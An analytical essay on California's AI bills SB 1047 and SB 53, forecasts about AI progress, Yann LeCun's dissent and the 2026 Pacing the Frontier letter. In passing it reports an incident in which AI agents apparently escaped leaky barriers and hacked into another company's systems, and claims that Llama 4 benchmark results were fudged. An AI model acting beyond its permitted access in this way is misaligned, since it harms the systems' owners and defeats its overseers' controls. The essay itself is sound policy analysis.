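Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that the state had no role in solving it. He therefore accepted, or at least did not dispute, much of what the bill's scientific supporters said about risk.

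Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This criticism is sensible, but it is at least as good an argument for a broader law as for no law. Also, the computing threshold only determined which developers had to test their models, and the tests themselves would have examined the risk.

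Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". His objection resembles Ng's argument for regulating uses. Regulating uses works well for a hiring tool, which does harm only where someone uses it, but less well for a general model that could help a person make a weapon, because the developer cannot tell in advance who will misuse it or where.

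Finally, he wanted rules to follow from "empirical evidence and science". He cited the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and risk analyses by his own state agencies. He named none of the scientists who had argued about the bill and did not mention the employees' letter or the polls. Readers cannot tell whether he found Li more convincing than Hinton or was mainly protecting an industry he described as including 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Relying on a federal institute was also risky a few weeks before a presidential election. The following January, President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the federal work on AI safety.

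### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would advise California on AI rules: Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished the report in June. Academia, industry and nonprofit groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Bengio and Helen Toner were among the experts who reviewed the draft.

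In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They recommended that the state "trust but verify", relying on companies' expertise but having outsiders check their claims. As a warning, they described how tobacco and oil companies had kept evidence of harm from the public, though they did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They favored public disclosure of safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. They also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law.

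Bommasani and colleagues were closer to the bill's supporters on evidence than one might expect from the veto message. They wrote that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. They also found that evidence of weapons risks had grown since the veto, and since their own draft. Much of it came from the companies. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

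Li's name on this report is more informative than another letter from Hinton would have been. She had opposed SB 1047 and had her own startup, so readers would have expected her to play down the risks. But the report had more than 20 contributors, and she may not have agreed with every sentence.

### SB 53 and its first year

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, using the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not require audits or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. A California State Assembly analysis noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

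Legislators did not always follow the experts. Bommasani and colleagues had generally advised against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because a small company can build a dangerous model, but SB 53 still has its $500 million revenue threshold. The group had also written in the same report that such a threshold could make sense if the aim was to protect startups.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection. The new protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer on another team could see the same danger and not be covered by them, though older state law still protects employees who report lawbreaking.

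SB 53's first major test was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. Another California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators also weakened the duty to report hacking after the industry lobbied them.

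Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, but the bill's wording leaves some doubt. It counted a model's unrequested autonomous behavior and the critical failure of technical controls as safety incidents, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company's systems did not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage more likely.

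The working group shares some responsibility for the gap. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California to start with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by reports, and to widen it as they learned more. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request would be more impressive if OpenAI had made it before the incident, when the company was not under pressure to show that it took safety seriously.

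So far, California's law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do, and outsiders still know little about whether companies obey it. Mission Local reported in September that state lawmakers found this "unclear". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, had predicted the problem because the state has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written from the opposite side, praises the law's limited scope but warns that its regular risk summaries could become a formality.

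### Was the working group better than open letters?

The working group had several advantages over the letters of 2024. A governor can learn from a letter which side a scientist is on, but rarely why equally qualified people disagree. Its signers also don't have to answer objections. Bommasani and colleagues published their reasoning, summarized the criticism they received and listed what they changed because of it. A legislator who disagreed with their advice on thresholds could see which step in the reasoning to reject. Their work also helped produce a law that Newsom signed and Anthropic endorsed.

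However, Newsom chose the group's leaders himself, after making his decision. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and he did not ask Hinton, Bengio or Russell to lead the group with her. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board including specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. The governor and legislative leaders would have shared the appointments. Members could not have a financial interest in any company they regulated, a rule that might have excluded some of the best-informed candidates.

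The group also avoided the hardest questions: whether developers should be liable for catastrophes and whether the state should be able to block a dangerous model. Its principles were so general that lawmakers could leave out mandatory audits and still say they had followed its advice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step and say California needs stronger outside evaluation. But Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, so this is not an independent assessment of it. Cuéllar, who helped write both reports, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the second, is at OpenAI. Neither move shows that their earlier advice was biased, but expert panels should expect questions about members' future employers as well as their current ones.

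On balance, the working group was a better source of advice on how to write a law, and it would have been more useful before the veto than after it. It could not have told Newsom how much risk Californians should accept, because that was a political choice. A fairer group would have had leaders from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute, published their financial interests, and asked them what evidence would change their minds.

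## Forecasts by researchers and executives compared with what happened

Part of the dispute over SB 1047 was about forecasts that Newsom could not check in September 2024, but the dates for many other predictions about AI have since passed. Forecasts aren't much use for comparing researchers with executives unless they give a date and an outcome that outsiders can check, because anyone can defend a vaguer forecast indefinitely.

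### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences the year before. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers of 1,714 researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047.

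Researchers answering the same question had given an expected date of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The date then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in about a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so researchers seem to have been reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

The wording of the questions mattered even more than the year. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so this date should be close to the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years, though they suggest that some respondents were thinking of when companies would adopt the machines, which takes longer than inventing them.

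They also asked for dates in two ways. When researchers named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, the combined answer on tasks was 17 years away. When researchers gave the chance for particular years instead, it was 34 years away. Someone telling a committee what "AI researchers expect" could therefore quote 2040, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

Narrower questions are easier to score. The researchers thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

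### Subject experts and skilled forecasters

Knowing a subject and forecasting well are different skills, and a 2022 tournament compared them. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions, mostly about world politics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers when it was written.

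The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given that an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI questions, including the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Subject knowledge apparently helped with AI, though four questions are too few to be sure.

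Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world got. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a legislator would have done better to use the median than to rely on the most impressive forecaster.

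The institute now surveys a standing group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that these experts expect much slower change than AI company leaders have warned of. According to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them answered questions about science in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people who worked in industry, 60 economists and 97 people who worked at policy think tanks.

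The experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The forecast looks bad only when one considers how little of that chance fell in the first 15 months. An even spread over the period would have put about 5 percent on a solution by the end of November 2026, and the experts probably weighted their forecast toward later years.

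A forecast from spring 2026 looked outdated even sooner. METR measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed 80 percent of the time on 3.4-hour tasks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

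In the same survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it came this century at all. To qualify, AI would have to beat 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the experts' record so far is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

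### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made the best-known dated forecast by an AI executive in March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of "the code" in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

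Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that the forecast had not come true. But Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, estimated that AI wrote closer to 50 percent of Anthropic's merged code, meaning code that engineers add to the company's shared programs. The estimate rested partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders could not check it either. Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit a miss than by the miss itself, and pointed out that he gains if people think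 AI is progressing fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was wrong about the date, and his "essentially all" was still somewhat too high after 14 months. But anyone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 because AI wrote so little code at the time was further off. A blogger at Daring Fireball had saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90 percent of all new lines of code, though this was a guess.

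Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends heavily on words he left undefined. "The code" could mean Anthropic's code or the world's. It could also include scripts that engineers have AI write, run once and delete. Redwood Research thought that counting these would bring the AI-written share of Anthropic's code in late 2025 close to 90 percent. People inside the company also use different figures. TechSpot quotes its finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that Claude wrote "90%-plus" of the code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding tool said in January 2026 that AI wrote all of his code, but one engineer's share is weak evidence of everyone else's.

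The share of lines written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI makes code easier to produce, so people produce more of it, including code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Judging a forecast also requires knowing how confident the speaker was. Redwood Research read Amodei's forecast as a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months. If that is right, one failure is weak evidence against him, because a well-calibrated forecaster's 65 percent predictions fail about one time in three. Amodei never gave a probability himself, so it is hard to say how wrong he was.

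### Other executives' forecasts

Amodei also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2025 Anthropic's models might reach a higher danger level, at which they could help an unskilled person make biological or chemical weapons. That May, Anthropic added the safeguards it had planned for that level to a new model, so the forecast counts as a success, though Anthropic both made it and judged the result. Amodei was also 70 to 80 percent confident that within two to four years, or March 2027 at the earliest, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields.

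Elon Musk made his clearest forecast about AI in April 2019, when he said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 it had none. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By then AI was better than most people at mathematics but worse than most at housework, and there is no agreed test for deciding whether his prediction came true.

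Sam Altman's forecasts have done better, partly because he worded them loosely. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did change how software companies work in 2025, but a critic could say most other companies carried on much as before. In June 2025 he predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly confirmed this.

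Mark Zuckerberg predicted in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one Meta project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). To check this forecast, an outsider would have to know how Meta divides the work on the project.

These are the forecasts that someone outside the companies can score, at least roughly:

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
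|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the olympiad result | Gold level in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same result | Gold level in July 2025 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Even chance by about 2050 that AI can solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
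| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | About 50% at Anthropic after 7 months |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models may reach the higher danger level in 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out in May 2025 |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI that finds new insights, probably in 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
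| Expert panel, August–September 2025 | 60% chance of AI help on a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8 |

The experts underestimated the speed of progress in every case, while the executives overestimated it whenever they were wrong. Executives who run the leading AI companies predicted recent progress in software and mathematics more accurately than the experts did, perhaps because they see unreleased models. Musk's failed predictions about robotaxis show that this does not make executives good forecasters in general.

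The comparison is also unfair to both groups. Surveys cover thousands of researchers, including those whose work is far from language models, whereas journalists remember an executive's forecast because it was bold. The survey average hides any researcher who correctly predicted the olympiad result. Nobody keeps a complete list of executives' forecasts, so executives can point to their successes afterward. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". He may well be right, but his memory of what he expected is much weaker evidence than a forecast he had written down.

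### Yann LeCun against Meta

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was skeptical while the company's executives were enthusiastic. LeCun, who opposed SB 1047, said in 2024 that language models would never be able to reason and plan as people do. The Financial Times article *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* reported that he was working on a different route to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. He proposed "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other data and predict the effects of actions.

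Zuckerberg backed language models instead. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. LeCun, who had spent more than a decade at Meta, now reported to Wang. Smith (2025) reported in November that LeCun planned to leave and start a company.

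The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarizes a Financial Times interview in which LeCun called language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He said that people at Meta would have liked him to keep quiet about this, and that he would not because of his integrity as a scientist. His willingness to leave fits that account. But he also called Wang inexperienced and plainly disliked reporting to him, so he had more than one reason to go.

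In the same interview, LeCun said that the "results were fudged a little bit" when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with impressive test scores. He said the team had used different versions of the models for different tests, choosing whichever did best, and that Zuckerberg was furious and lost confidence in everyone involved.

Meta published its reply in April 2025, months before LeCun spoke. DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, the vice president responsible, denied that Meta had cheated by training the models on the test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users had noticed to differences between the cloud services running the models. His denial and LeCun's claim could both be true, because Meta could have used a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

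LeCun's statement is believable mainly because it agrees with evidence that did not come from him. Many outside testers who tried to reproduce the scores in 2025 could not, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*, and The Decoder notes that the use of several versions became public almost as soon as Meta released the models. LeCun's own word is weaker evidence because he said he had hardly worked on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have learned about the tests from colleagues. His claim also embarrassed a project he had thought misguided from the start.

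### LeCun's claims and AI in late 2026

LeCun's 2024 claim says "never", so it sets no date for checking it, but it can still be wrong. By late 2026, systems built on language models were reasoning and planning well enough to do a good deal of skilled work. Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

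LeCun has adjusted his argument. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much less predictable. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples: a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no car can yet drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and no robot can do a new task without training.

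The examples are good, and he has been right so far about the physical world. But anyone who took his 2024 statement literally would not have expected AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis two years later. He could answer that the systems of 2026 are no longer plain language models, since companies also train them by trial and error and give them tools. That may be a fair technical point, but it defends his claim by narrowing it, much as Amodei defended his by saying "on many teams".

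Zuckerberg was right that language models could still improve a lot, but that didn't guarantee Meta a good model, as was clear with Llama 4. The question LeCun cares about most, whether this kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, remains open.

His interests have also changed, because he is now an executive, as founder and executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing world models. Constantin's *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for the company in June 2026, and investors will be more willing to fund an alternative if they think language models are a dead end. But he did not adopt the view to suit the company. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) notes that he has doubted since the early days of ChatGPT that larger language models would be enough, and for most of that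 time his employer was spending heavily on them.

### How far researchers differ among themselves

LeCun's technical doubts were less unusual than his fame as a dissenter suggests. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering. Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

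The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
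| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some people see AI as a tool that its users can control, and they tend to think the risks are overstated and future systems will have no goals of their own. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. In this sample, academics and people in industry gave fairly similar answers, and both groups differed greatly from safety researchers.

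Field's sample is weak. The response rate was only 10 percent, and at most about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program Field also belonged to, so they are a poor basis for any claim about safety researchers in general.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about the arguments for worrying. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may go looking for the arguments. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain LeCun's lack of worry, because he has debated them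 in public for years.

### Why a good record on capabilities says little about catastrophe

Amodei has been closer than LeCun on what language models can do, but that doesn't necessarily make him more likely to be right about the danger, on which they disagree completely. LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

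In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, including human extinction. The test was limited, since only 38 questions had answers and few of them concerned AI, but the results don't support treating short-term accuracy as a sign of good judgment about extinction.

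Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on more than its capabilities. Somebody has to misuse the AI, or it has to act against people's wishes, and then the safeguards have to fail. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. These experts therefore think the pace of progress matters a great deal, but they consider a catastrophe unlikely even if progress is rapid.

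LeCun and Amodei could agree on every test score and still disagree about the risks. LeCun blamed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident on ordinary bad engineering. He told Forlini that the agents followed their instructions and that the barriers around them were "leaky and horribly designed". Someone more worried could accept that description and reply that companies will keep building leaky barriers while the agents get better at finding the leaks. Neither man's record on language models helps much in predicting how companies will behave under pressure.

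A person's record of forecasting AI capabilities matters when their reassurances about AI risk depend on those forecasts. Progress since 2023 has badly weakened LeCun's argument that language models could not plan, but not his argument that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone.

Forecasts of smaller disasters will eventually provide a better test. The median expert on the panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. People who make such forecasts now, with dates and numbers, will have a track record on predicting harm long before anyone can score a prediction about 2100.

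## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier letter: staff and executives sign together

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development. The signers ranged from junior engineers to Anthropic's chief executive, so it is hard to tell how much the letter expressed the views of staff rather than those of their employers.

### What the signers asked for

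*Pacing the Frontier* is only a few sentences long. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and might improve faster than people could understand or control them. The signers said the world might need to "buy time", but competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the government to support an international effort to create the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

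The signers did not ask any company to pause or slow down yet. They proposed no law, agency or speed limit, and they promised nothing on their employers' behalf. Unlike the signers of the 2023 statement, they did not mention human extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

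The letter's modest wording attracted people who disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

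Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to machines replacing humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because it won more signatures. But because of that ambiguity, a signature shows only that someone wanted the option of a slowdown, and reveals little about how dangerous they thought AI was. The signers' own comments reveal more. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder."

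### How many signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from launch day, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. All but 18 of these 1,134 people worked at four companies. The total reached 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and Willison later gave it as 1,324. By then the signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had started his own company.

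On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask divided the latest counts by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for three of the companies:

| Employer | Signers at launch | Share of staff that evening | What its leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Chief executive signed, company endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Chief scientist signed, company endorsed the letter |
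| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Head of AI safety signed |
| Meta | 62 | No figure | Chief scientist signed, chief executive criticized rivals' "doom" |

The percentages are rough. Trask based the Google figure on about 10,000 employees, roughly the size of Google DeepMind, but some signers worked in other parts of Google, which has well over 100,000. The signers also included a recruiter and an account executive, and there is no count of the researchers among them. thezvi observes that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people at these companies signed.

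More than 90 percent of Anthropic's staff had not signed on the first day, but some may not have seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but disliked signing petitions. The number of signatures therefore can't show what a typical employee thinks, though it does show that worry about automated AI research extends well beyond the few people who have resigned over safety.

### Signing alongside the chief executive

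Calling the signers "employees" is accurate but misleading, because they included executives. Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The day after the launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

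The executives' involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of what staff independently believe. An engineer at Anthropic who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage and might help the engineer's career. Nearly a quarter of the signers still withheld their names, perhaps because they feared their managers or did not want strangers contacting them.

Signatures from Meta are probably more informative. On the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg said rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling the technology would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Meta had also just backed a letter that presented openly released models as the way to make AI safe. The 62 Meta employees who signed, including the company's chief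 scientist, Shengjia Zhao, took a different position from their chief executive.

Executives' signatures add weight to one claim in the letter, that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, because executives know what their companies believe and plan. But executives also benefit if investors think their companies are close, so the claim does not clearly go against their interests.

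The claim that no company can slow down alone deserves more suspicion, because it excuses the companies from acting. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that "they could just stop." The signers answer that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each score 3 points if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it would score 4 and the other 0. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, although both would prefer 3.

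A company in that position could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop first. But a company that only wanted credit for being worried would behave the same way, at least until someone proposed a rule that would require a real sacrifice from it. Companies can also stop for a while on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter, forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

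### An earlier letter that put pressure on leaders

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter aimed at their own companies. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the signers urged their employers to resist pressure to loosen such limits. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

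OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The staff may have affected the deal's terms, but they did not prevent it. Google's employees had been more successful in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, and the company let the contract expire.

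People who signed the military letter risked annoying their employers while a valuable contract was under discussion, so their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than most of those on *Pacing the Frontier*. But they mainly made a moral claim about what the military should be allowed to do with AI, while the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were partly describing their own work, which they know better than any outsider.

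### From an option to slow down to a call for it

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, one of the July signers, announced on September 9 that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Resigning was a greater personal sacrifice than signing the letter, which his chief executive had also signed. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after his announcement.

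Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went further than the letter by calling for slower progress now. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed on social media. Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. If this has not happened by March 2027, Amodei can still defend his warning because he said only that it "could" happen.

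He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Those controls would also keep advanced chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits are large,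 and companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture."

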